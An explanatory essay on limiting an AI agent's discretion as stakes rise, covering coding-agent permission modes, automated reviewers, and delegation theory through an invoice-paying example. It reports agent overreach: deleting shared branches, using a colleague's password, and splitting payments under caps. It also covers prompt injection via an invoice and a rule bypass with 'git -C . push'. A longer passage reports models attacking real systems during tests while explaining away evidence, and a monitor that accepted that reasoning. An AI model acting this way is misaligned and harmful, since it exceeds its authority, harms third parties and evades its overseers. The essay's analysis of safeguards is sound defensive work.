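# When to narrow an AI agent's discretion as stakes rise

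## What is delegated discretion, and how can it be narrowed?

Delegated discretion is the set of choices an agent may make for a person or organisation, called the principal, without asking first. The agent may be an employee, a lawyer, a broker or an AI agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. A chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send has almost no discretion, but the same model has a good deal if it has access to the mailbox and permission to send.

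*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the assignment of tasks. Principals accept this because an agent is often faster than they are or knows things they do not. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which discusses OpenAI's coding agent Codex, argues that a team of expert agents cannot stop every few minutes to ask whether it may fetch a web page. Knowledge can matter as much as speed. An agent that has just read two hundred files may know which of them a change will affect, and a principal would have to read them too to decide with the same information.

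A company might have an AI agent pay its supplier invoices, which range from about $20 to $200,000 for machinery. For each invoice, the agent looks for a matching purchase order and delivery note, decides whether the bill is right, picks a payment date and sends the money. It does in minutes what would take an accounts clerk a day. Because it reads every delivery note, it also has information the finance director doesn't, such as the two boxes missing from last Tuesday's pallet. But it could pay the same bill twice, or pay a fraudster who sends a convincing letter about new bank details.

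Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty that an agent's motives may differ from its principal's. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a flawed training objective can still pull an agent's behaviour away from what its principal wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, all of which could also apply in an accounts department. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes too far in pursuing it, for example by using a colleague's password from a shared folder when it is locked out of the bank's website. A mistaken agent might take a duplicate invoice for a new one. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a line in a PDF invoice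 telling it to change the supplier's bank details. A misaligned agent would pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the post.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the principal asked for, and vague instructions make it more likely. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work on a codebase. The agent targeted the branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which may have been someone else's. Neither user meant to give the agent that choice. Similarly, a company that tells its agent to pay what the company owes this month, with no other limit, leaves the agent to decide what is owed.

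### Ways of narrowing discretion

The company can start by limiting the kinds of action the agent may take. It might let the agent pay existing suppliers but not add new ones or change anyone's bank details. Such a limit can fail if its wording misses another way to do the same thing. Users of Claude Code can forbid commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, but Anthropic warns that this rule doesn't block the same command written as "git -C . push". Similarly, a ban on adding suppliers achieves little if the agent can rename an existing one.

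A cap is an upper limit below which the agent may choose freely, for instance $1,000 per payment. It is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about the individual bill. It usually needs a second limit, such as a total per supplier, because otherwise the agent could pay a $6,000 bill in six parts. The company must also decide whether a payment above the cap should fail or wait for a person.

When approval is required beforehand, the agent can't act until a person responds to an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action. If the agent prepares a $12,000 payment, the prompt shows the clerk the payee, the amount and the matching order, and the supplier isn't paid unless the clerk allows it. A single answer can also apply to more actions than the clerk intends. Many of Claude Code's prompts include the option "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user chooses it for a shell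 command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves that answer as a lasting rule for the whole project.

With review afterwards, the agent pays first, and every Friday the clerk checks the week's payments and tries to recover any made in error. Anthropic offers a mode of this kind for file edits, where a user can compare the old and new versions at leisure. Review afterwards suits payments less well because, although an honest supplier will refund a duplicate, money sent to a fraudster may be gone by Friday.

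Isolation, which programmers call sandboxing, restricts what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox determines which files and networks Codex can touch, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The invoice agent could work on a copy of the ledger, with no connection to the bank, and produce a list of payments for someone else to make. That is very safe, but the agent no longer pays any invoices. Anthropic describes the same problem in programming, where anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

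Limits on time or budget cap the total damage. The company could give the agent its own bank account, deposit $20,000 each Monday, and let the arrangement lapse after three months unless someone renews it. The agent could still waste the full $20,000 in any given week.

The company can also use escalation, which moves the decision to a more senior person. Payments above $50,000 might go to the finance director, for example. Unlike ordinary approval, escalation prevents the clerk who set the agent to work from approving the payment. Organisations that use Claude Code can do something similar with centrally managed settings that individual developers cannot override.

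### Permission modes in late 2026

Makers of coding agents offer these limits as permission modes. A mode sets which actions the agent can take in a session without asking, and users can usually switch modes with a keystroke or a menu.

Under the most cautious arrangement, the agent asks a person each time it wants to act. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reading is allowed without approval, and the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

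Standing rules can replace some of those answers by allowing, refusing or requiring approval for a whole class of actions in advance. Anthropic's Claude Code checks its rules in a fixed order (deny, then ask, then allow) and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose the company denies payments to new bank accounts, asks about payments in foreign currency and allows anything under $1,000. An $800 payment in euros then prompts a request for approval, and an $800 payment to a new account is blocked. OpenAI uses the same three categories for its own staff's use of Codex, which may contact expected internet addresses, may not contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

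The software enforces rules of this sort, whereas an instruction typed to the model only affects what the model attempts. When an automated reviewer is on, Claude Code does treat a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action, but the remark can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to use a deny rule.

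An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks another model's actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode first applies standing rules, with some exceptions. It then allows reading and most edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the particular action and what makes it dangerous. A general statement such as "you can force-push" (overwrite shared history) has no effect. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

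Codex's reviewer already follows a rule that narrows discretion as stakes rise. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the reviewer replaces the person who answers the agent's requests and does not extend what the agent can reach. That is true, but the principal has still given up some control, because a second model now decides requests that used to go to a person.

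The last arrangement has no checks, or almost none. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot reach anything of value. The options in three products correspond roughly as follows, with Cursor's taken from its *Run Modes*.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual | Read-only sandbox, asking before edits and commands | Allowlist mode with an empty list |
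| Standing rules | Allow, ask and deny rules; "dontAsk" mode refuses whatever nobody has approved in advance | Rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands | Allowlist mode |
| Automated reviewer | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Few or no checks | "bypassPermissions" mode | Full access | Run Everything |
| Usual starting point, late 2026 | Auto mode | Asking a person at the sandbox's edge | Auto-review |

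The bottom row changed during 2026. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer, the default was still to ask before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the reviewer from 14 August, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps on those plans. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripted runs still start in Manual, where an action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for it in advance, because nobody is there to answer. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, also start in Manual. Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May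 2026 and a week later shipped Auto-review as the recommended default.

OpenAI still has a person approve some actions by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page as it stood in September 2026, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app must enable the other two modes in settings before they can choose them. Despite its name, "Ask for approval" lets the agent edit files and run routine commands in its workspace without asking. The agent asks before using the internet or working outside the workspace. OpenAI also bases its advice for Codex on how easily the user can undo a mistake. It recommends letting the agent edit files in folders under version control, which keeps old copies of files, and giving it read-only access to other folders.

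Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, and suggested in April 2026 that this might happen as early as the end of that year. Employees have limits too, and few companies would let a new accounts clerk send $200,000 without a second signature.

### Stakes and verifiability

Stakes are how much harm a wrong action could do, including how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed and who bears it. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an action or result is right. Tomašev and colleagues likewise treat the severity of failure, reversibility and verifiability as separate features of a task. They give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending one to an outsider as an example of an irreversible task. They class mathematical proofs as easy to verify and open-ended research as hard to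 verify. They want stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, and either a trusted agent or expensive oversight for tasks that are hard to verify.

Four invoices show that stakes and verifiability vary independently:

- A courier's bill for $20 matches an order and a signed delivery note. Little depends on it, and a clerk can check it in seconds.
- A bill for $200,000 covers a packing machine. The machine is standing in the warehouse, the price is in the contract, and one call to a known number confirms the bank account. The stakes are ten thousand times higher in money, but the check takes perhaps ten minutes.
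- A bill for $60 covers an hour of telephone advice. Nobody logged the call, and finding out whether it took place would cost more than $60.
- A bill for $200,000 covers a consultancy's redesign of the company's safety procedures. The report has arrived, but it may be two years before anyone can tell whether the advice was any good.

A $1,000 cap treats the machine and the consultancy alike, but an approval prompt could be very useful for the machine because the clerk has something definite to check. The clerk could study the same prompt for the consultancy at length and still learn very little about whether the money was well spent. The cap also lets the telephone bill through without a check, which is probably right for one bill but may be wrong for five hundred.

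When Anthropic announced that the automated reviewer would be the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the common intuition that an agent should have less freedom as the stakes rise, but a slower and less informed person may decide worse than the agent would have. The company with the invoices still needs to know whether the agent should have less freedom over a $200,000 payment than over a $20 one, and if so, which of the limits to use and from what point.

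## How can the stakes of an action be judged before it is taken?

The company with the invoices could judge the stakes of a payment by its amount, which is easy because the amount appears on every bill. However, two payments of the same size can lead to very different losses, and some large losses come from payments that look trivial.

### The parts of stakes

Suppose the agent pays an honest supplier's $6,000 bill twice. If the company recovers 95% of such duplicates on average and spends $50 of a clerk's time doing so, the mistake costs $350. If the agent instead sends $6,000 to a fraudster, the company might recover only 10% and lose $5,450, including the same $50 of clerk time. The second mistake costs almost sixteen times as much because it is harder to reverse.

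Now suppose the agent misreads a fuel surcharge and pays $4 too much on each of 10,000 delivery bills from 400 suppliers. Nobody would set up an approval process over one $4 error, but together the errors total $40,000. If the clerk earns $30 an hour, spends an hour on each supplier and recovers 80% of the money, the company still loses $20,000, made up of $8,000 in unrecovered payments and $12,000 in wages.

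| Mistake | Sent in error | Recovered | Cost of recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bill paid twice | $6,000 | $5,700 | $50 | $350 |
| One payment to a fraudster | $6,000 | $600 | $50 | $5,450 |
| $4 too much on each of 10,000 bills | $40,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

Repetition matters more for an AI agent than for clerks because ten copies of the same agent are likely to misread a surcharge in the same way. Ten clerks would probably misread different things, and one of them might notice a colleague's error. Repetition also makes errors harder to reverse. One supplier will refund $4 after a short email, but getting refunds from 400 suppliers takes a clerk ten weeks.

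The table counts only the company's own losses. If the agent wrongly holds back $6,000 from a self-employed electrician, the company loses nothing and earns a little interest, but the electrician may miss the rent. A company that set its limits by its own losses would let the agent delay payments without restriction.

The company also has to decide before it knows which mistake, if any, the agent is about to make. Suppose a letter announces new bank details for a $6,000 bill. If one such letter in 50 is fraudulent, paying without a check costs $109 on average, and a ten-minute call to a known number costs $5. If only one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the average cost is about $5.45 and the call is barely worth making. Few companies know which rate is closer to their own. For the $200,000 packing machine, the call is worth making at either rate, because the average loss is about $180 even at one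 in 1,000. The average also understates how much a large loss can hurt, since a company with $150,000 in the bank can survive 33 losses of $5,450 over several years but perhaps not one loss of $180,000, although the totals are about the same.

### The same action in different places

Anthropic has graded its coding agent's actions by the size and reversibility of the harm, on a scale from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Actions are easier to grade afterward, because the type of action is often a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

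The stakes of uploading code, a routine task for a coding agent, depend on where the code goes. Uploading it to the team's private repository lets colleagues use it, but anyone can copy it from a public repository, and deleting it later does not remove the copies. Claude Code's automated reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. It also receives the current state of the repository before any command that could discard unsaved work, since the same command might destroy a day's work in one folder and nothing in another.

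Two actions that the reviewer stopped inside Anthropic show how quickly the stakes can change during a task. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Stopping a single process is usually unremarkable, but in the other case the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

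For the invoice agent, the relevant context includes whether the bank account is the one the company used last month, whether the goods have arrived, and how many similar payments the agent has already made that day. Some of this context is in the company's records, but other relevant facts, such as whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, may not be.

### Sorting tools by consequence

An agent can have hundreds of tools, and few users will read the description of each one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a language model could sort tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" would apply to every tool that deletes. The paper also reports a separate study of how people use such rules.

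The model labeled each tool by its type of action, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. It also labeled the sensitivity of the data and whether the tool's effects stay in the user's own environment or reach other people, money or the physical world. A tool that reads bank records, for example, performs a harmless type of action on sensitive data.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 implementations of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools using only their names, descriptions and lists of inputs, and they agreed closely. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model matched all the human action labels for 69% of the test tools and the main action for 90%. It agreed with people on data sensitivity for about 78% and on outside effects for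 about 87%. Across all 120 tools, simple keyword matching produced an exact match for 43%, compared with 72.5% for the model.

Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably score higher on an ordinary collection. But an overall score weights errors equally even when their consequences are very different. Labeling a harmless tool as one that deletes causes an unnecessary prompt or block, while labeling a deletion tool as harmless exempts it from the user's rule against deletion, so the agent can delete files without anyone being told. When Yan simulated "never" rules for each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

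Yan also tried sending a tool to the user whenever the model had low confidence in its labels. That lowered the dangerous errors from 14% to 11% and raised the unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The first rate is a share of the tools that delete, and the second is a share of the harmless tools. If an agent has 100 tools and 10 of them delete, the change catches 0.3 more deletion tools on average and interrupts the user over 2.7 more harmless ones, or nine extra interruptions for each extra deletion tool caught. That could be worthwhile if the deletions are permanent.

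A bigger problem is that the model's confidence was rarely low when it should have been. It fell below the cut-off for only 3 of the 120 tools. Yet when Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

The model also sorts tools rather than individual calls, so a payment tool gets the same label whether the agent is sending $20 to the courier or $200,000 to an account opened yesterday. The people who made the reference labels saw only the tools' descriptions, so the test could not reveal a tool that does more than its description states. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The company could still use it to find which of its agent's tools can spend money, and then check the payee and the amount separately.

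### When the agent misjudges the stakes

Telling an agent to stop and ask whenever the stakes are high relies on the agent's own judgement of the stakes, which can be badly wrong. A company might use this approach because the agent often knows more about its situation than the person who wrote its rules.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The stakes depended almost entirely on whether the systems they attacked were real, because an attack that would only be an exercise in a simulation could then harm strangers.

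In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model encountered a great deal of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed this evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. The original model had clearly done so for about 1% in its reasoning during the incident. The comparison is not quite even, since Anthropic asked the copies directly and the original model had to raise the question itself. But inattention cannot explain most of the gap, because the original model did not address the question in 27% of cases and described the evidence as part of the simulation in the other 72%.

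Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and distinguishes it from recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm. Better evidence did not remove the recklessness. Anthropic's researchers strengthened the signs that the surroundings were real and reran the model from one point in the record. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, as before. It gave up its original route only when a line of output contained an unambiguous statement that the system was live. In another incident, a different model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise.

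The model's judgement also seems to have worsened as it went along. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. An accounts agent that has already paid forty bills from a supplier might likewise explain away the first sign that the supplier does not exist.

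Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the worst incident made a similar mistake. It accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

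The conditions were unusual because the models were told to attack something and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Even so, the 79% result suggests that the model could judge the stakes but that its own course of action interfered with its judgment. A company that wants a second opinion on a payment should probably give the reviewer the bill, the order and the bank details, but not the agent's justification for the payment.

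### Splitting to stay under a threshold

A cap still works when the agent misjudges the stakes. But people who know a limit can arrange to stay under it, and public procurement has good data on how often they do. Many countries let officials use a simpler procedure for contracts below a certain value, and those officials often estimate the value themselves.

Hungarian law let state bodies invite suppliers of their choice for goods and services worth less than 25 million forints, about €82,000. The investigative outlet Atlatszo found bids of 24,999,999 forints. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) studied a Hungarian reform of this kind and found that buyers set contract values to avoid auctions. Szucs estimates that the extra discretion raised prices and led officials to choose less productive contractors.

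The Czech Republic also let officials preselect bidders below new thresholds, and Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just beneath them. Among the manipulated contracts, the winner was three times as likely to be a firm with hidden owners. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found that when the thresholds changed in 2012 and 2016, contract values moved to the new ones, which makes an innocent explanation for the bunching, such as a common project size, less likely. Limiting discretion also lowered final prices.

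Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, examined about 120,000 contracts in Colombia, where officials must hold an auction even for small purchases but may use a simpler type below each of two thresholds. The thresholds depend on a public body's annual budget, so the authors could compare bodies with similar budgets and different thresholds. They found extra contracts just under each threshold, equal to 60% of the comparison group's contracts in that range for the lower threshold and 27% for the upper one.

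They also distinguish two ways of getting under a limit. In one example, the threshold is $7,112 and the purchase would cost $7,250. The official can lower the estimate to $6,900, which they call shifting, or split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000 each. Colombia prohibits only splitting. Shifting appears to be the main method at the lower threshold and splitting at the upper one. An AI agent that pays bills cannot easily change the price, but it could split the payment. An agent that prepares cost estimates could use either method.

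Around Colombia's lower threshold, the manipulation did almost no harm. It had no detectable effect on the number of bidders, the length of contracts or the gap between estimated and final prices. The results may differ from those in Hungary and the Czech Republic because Colombian officials below the threshold still had to run an open auction, whereas Hungarian and Czech officials could choose who was allowed to compete. If so, a company should worry more about splitting when its agent has almost complete freedom below the cap than when a less demanding check still applies there.

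Government agencies can split rules as well as purchases. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts apply stricter review to regulations of vast economic and political significance. *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance* (Hemel, 2025) describes how an agency can respond by "slicing" one large rule into several smaller ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention restricted evictions through a series of orders lasting one to four months each, and the Supreme Court struck the policy down only after the fifth. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency issued emissions limits for existing coal plants but postponed those for existing gas plants. Hemel regards this as arguably another case of slicing.

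It can be hard to tell slicing from doing less. If an agency wanted to regulate twenty-six industries and settles for one, the limit has worked. But there is no clear point between one and twenty-six at which evasion begins. Hemel adds that small steps can improve a policy, because an agency can learn from the first industry before it regulates the second. Similarly, if the agent sends $10 to a new bank account and waits for the supplier to confirm that it arrived before sending the other $5,990, splitting the payment makes it safer.

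### Counting related acts together

The usual remedy is to treat a series of related acts as one. US law prohibits people from dividing a cash transaction to avoid the $10,000 threshold at which banks must report it. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the US Defense Acquisition University, similarly states that federal agencies must not divide a large purchase merely to use simplified procedures. Both rules depend on the reason for splitting, which makes them hard to apply to an AI agent. After a $6,000 payment fails, an agent might send six payments of $1,000 just because it is trying to finish the job. The company would do better to limit the total, regardless of motive.

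It then has to decide which payments belong together. To detect contract splitting, Ivars and Olave Cruz grouped contracts in which the same buyer bought the same type of thing within seven days, with similar durations and estimated values within 30% of each other. They call the method naive. It would catch the two $4,000 contracts, but miss a $5,500 contract and a $1,750 contract signed on the same day, or two equal contracts signed two weeks apart. A looser test would catch more of these but also group unrelated purchases, such as two deliveries of paper to different offices.

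A series of rules is also hard to judge in advance. Hemel considers whether courts could do so by asking what else the agency could do under the same legal theory, but judges would then have to imagine regulations that nobody has written. The Supreme Court arguably did this in 2014, when it rejected a greenhouse-gas rule because the same reading of the law would have covered millions of small sources. But the agency had already admitted that it would, so the Court had little to guess.

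Judging the series afterwards requires no such imagination, and tax courts routinely treat several completed steps as one transaction. But the decision may come too late. By the time a court rules on the last regulation in a series, power plants may have installed new equipment to comply with the first. The company would have the same problem if it limited payments to any one bank account to $5,000 a month. If an agent paid a fraudulent $6,000 bill in six payments of $1,000, the limit would block only the sixth, after $5,000 had gone.

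The company has an advantage over a court here because it can often see the whole commitment at the start. If the payment software checks the full bill against the cap before releasing any part of it, the company never pays the first $1,000. This check fails if the fraudster sends six separate bills for $1,000, so the company also needs to check the monthly total. If it runs several agents, they need to share that total, or each could pay the same account up to the limit.

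Neither check would catch the fuel surcharge mistake. The agent overpays each of the 400 suppliers by about $100 over the year, $4 at a time, which is far too little to trigger any cap or limit on a supplier's total. The payments have only the mistake in common, so the company cannot group them until someone finds it. A clerk who checked a random sample of fifty small bills in the first week would have a good chance of finding it.

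## Does the theory of delegation say that discretion should shrink as stakes rise?

In the model that most economists start from, higher stakes are no reason to give an agent less discretion. Bengt Holmström introduced the model in 1977 and published it in *On the Theory of Delegation* in 1984. The model describes a principal who lacks the agent's knowledge, cannot pay the agent to decide better, and can only restrict its choices.

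The model concerns amounts, so suppose the company also lets its AI agent order packing film every month. The right order is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000, and only the agent has read the sales forecasts, which show the right amount. The agent would always order $10,000 too much if it could choose freely, perhaps because its training rewarded it for avoiding shortages. Economists use the term "bias" for this gap between what the agent would choose and what the principal would want.

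Orders are measured in units of $100,000. The right order is θ (theta), the actual order is a, and the agent's bias, b, is 0.1. The agent prefers an order of θ + b. The company loses s(a − θ)², where s measures the stakes. Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss. If s is $12,000, an order that is off by $10,000 in either direction costs $120, and one that is off by $50,000 costs $3,000.

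### Why the stakes drop out

This agent always errs upwards, so the useful limit is a cap, c. The agent orders θ + b if that is below the cap, and otherwise orders c. The best cap follows in three steps:

1. The cap changes the order only when θ + b is above c, which means when θ is above c − b.
2. In those months θ is equally likely to be anywhere between c − b and 1, so its average is (1 + c − b)/2. With squared losses, the best single order for a group of months is the average of the right orders.
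3. The agent orders c in all of those months, so the best cap satisfies c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

For packing film, the best cap is $90,000. It constrains the agent when the right order is between $80,000 and $100,000, and those orders average $90,000. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a more general version of this condition, which is that the principal should set the cap at whatever it would choose if it knew only that the cap constrained the agent.

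In the 80% of months when the cap has no effect, the squared error is b². In the rest, the errors are spread evenly from $10,000 too much to $10,000 too little, and the average squared error is b²/3. The average loss over all months is therefore s(b² − 4b³/3). If the company ignored the agent, its best choice would be to order $50,000 every month.

| Arrangement | Average loss | If s is $12,000 | If s is $1.2 million |
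|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders, with a $90,000 cap | 0.0087s | $104 | $10,400 |
| Agent orders, with no cap | 0.01s | $120 | $12,000 |
| Company always orders $50,000 | 0.083s | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Raising the stakes multiplies every row by the same number, so the same row stays smallest and the best cap doesn't change. Higher stakes raise the cost of the agent's bias and the value of its knowledge by the same factor. In the table's example, letting the agent order at all saves $880 a month, and adding the cap saves only $16 more.

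Stakes can also rise because the decision gets bigger, and then the cap should go up. If the right order could be anything up to $200,000 and the agent still ordered $10,000 too much, the best cap would be $190,000. Full freedom would still cost $120 a month, but a fixed order of $100,000 would now cost $4,000. Delegation is worth more when the principal knows less about what the right action will be, which political scientists call the uncertainty principle. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the principle holds in Holmström's model if the range widens evenly on both sides, but also gives an example with three possible outcomes where it fails.

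### Mistakes that cost more in one direction

Now suppose the company orders an adhesive that spoils within a month, and that ordering too much costs k times as much as ordering too little by the same amount. Raising the cap slightly increases the loss at a rate of kb² in months when an order at the cap is too large, and reduces it at a rate of (1 − c)² in months when an order at the cap is too small. These rates are equal at the best cap, so c = 1 − b√k.

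When k is 1, this is the earlier formula. The best cap falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when k is 4, and to 0.5, or $50,000, when k is 25. When k is 25, giving the agent no cap is worse than not delegating. With s at $12,000, an uncapped agent would cost the company $3,000 a month, compared with $2,778 for the best fixed order and $1,800 for an agent with the $50,000 cap. If k reaches 81, the best cap is $10,000, which is the smallest order this agent would ever choose, so it has no discretion left.

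Higher stakes therefore justify a tighter cap when they make going too far worse relative to not going far enough. Payments to new bank accounts are an example, since $6,000 sent to a fraudster may be gone for good and a day's delay usually does very little harm. But an agent that can freeze stolen company cards does more harm by freezing too few than too many, and if k is a quarter, the best cap rises to 0.95.

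### Ruinous losses

A mistake that could bankrupt the company seems an obvious reason for a lower cap, but it depends on what would cause the bankruptcy.

If harm depends only on the size of the error, not its direction, the best cap is still 1 − b, however steeply harm rises with the error. Raising a cap c slightly adds the harm from an error of size b and removes the harm from an error of size 1 − c, and these are equal when c is 1 − b. Suppose an order that is off by more than $30,000 would bankrupt the company. With a $90,000 cap, the agent's order is never off by more than $10,000. A company that always orders $50,000 can be off by as much as $50,000, so the risk of ruin is a reason to delegate if the agent's bias is small and known.

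The answer changes if a large order is dangerous even when it is the right one. Suppose the company's bank withdraws its credit after any order above $70,000. Lowering the cap from $90,000 to $70,000 raises the average loss from ordering errors by $80 a month, but the agent would otherwise exceed $70,000 in 40% of months. The lower cap is therefore worthwhile if losing the bank's credit would cost more than $200, as it surely would. The company would want the same limit on an unbiased agent or on its finance director.

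### Larger and less certain bias

A larger bias directly lowers the best cap, from $80,000 for a bias of $20,000 to $70,000 for a bias of $30,000. With a bias of $50,000, the company should take the decision back, because the agent always wants to order at least $50,000, which is also the most it should be allowed to order.

Higher stakes can matter indirectly if they increase the bias. A fraudster has more reason to plant instructions for an agent that can send $200,000 than for one that can send $20.

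A company that buys an AI agent is unlikely to know the agent's bias exactly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply Holmström's model to AI agents whose bias is uncertain, and suggest that the cap could represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. They find that the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap. Because the bias is squared, even a small chance of a large bias can lower the cap a lot. For example, an agent with a 96% chance of being unbiased and a 4% chance of always ordering $50,000 too much has an average bias of only $2,000. But its best cap is $90,000, the same as for an agent known to always order $10,000 too much.

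Evidence about an agent can therefore justify a higher cap even if the agent has not changed. Learning more about its behaviour reduces the variance, which raises the cap as much as if training had reduced the squared mean bias by the same amount. Bergemann and colleagues also find that lower average bias and better knowledge of the bias each make the other more valuable, because a well-aligned agent gets more discretion and the company has more to gain from knowing how the agent will use that discretion.

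When the agent's bias is uncertain, the best cap does fall if large errors are disproportionately harmful. Suppose losses rise with the fourth power of the error, so doubling the error multiplies the loss by sixteen. The best cap is still $90,000 for an agent known to order $10,000 too much, but it falls to about $78,000 for the agent with a 4% chance of a $50,000 bias. The more the largest errors dominate the loss, the closer the cap gets to $50,000, the right cap for the worst agent the company might have. This is probably what many people mean when they say that high stakes call for tighter limits.

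The company can't reliably set the cap by asking the agent how biased it is, because a badly biased agent would claim to be nearly unbiased to get a looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with squared losses, no menu of options does better than a single cap. According to *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018), the same is true for any principal who is sufficiently averse to risk. A less risk-averse principal can gain by offering a choice between a range of moderate actions and a set that includes more extreme actions but leaves out the middle. The less biased agents choose the extreme set because they sometimes want its low options.

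### Does closer alignment earn more freedom?

The formula 1 − b seems to imply that a better-aligned agent should always have more freedom. Political scientists call this the ally principle, and Anesi and Seidmann point out that it combines two claims: that the principal does better with a less biased agent, and that the principal should let that agent do everything it would let a more biased one do, and more. Both are true in Holmström's model, but the second can fail when there are only a few possible right answers.

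Suppose the right order is always nothing, $50,000 or $100,000, with equal probability. If the agent's bias is at most $25,000, the company can permit only those three orders and get the right one every time. An agent that wants to order $20,000 too much would rather order the right amount than overshoot by $50,000. Removing the options in between therefore helps the company more than any cap could. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to telling jurors in a murder trial that they may not convict on a lesser charge as a compromise.

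With a larger bias, the agent would start choosing the next order up, so the company has to change the options. Their formula gives the following permitted orders:

| Agent's bias | Orders the company should permit |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0, $50,000, $100,000 |
| $30,000 | about $3,000, $57,000, $103,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000, $70,000, $110,000 |
| $60,000 | $30,000, $90,000 |

The agents with $30,000 and $40,000 biases have equal freedom because each has three options, though the options differ. The company drops an option only when the bias passes $50,000. As the number of possible right orders grows, the solution approaches Holmström's, so the finding matters most for decisions with few possible right answers. AI agents make many of these, such as whether to pay, hold or reject a bill.

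The claim that less bias is better can fail too, if the agent has to work to find the right answer. Ball and Gao show that a principal can then prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. To make the agent investigate, the principal forbids the action the agent would take if it had learned nothing. This hurts the principal less when the agent is slightly biased, because the agent's default then differs from the principal's. With an unbiased agent, the principal would often want the forbidden action too.

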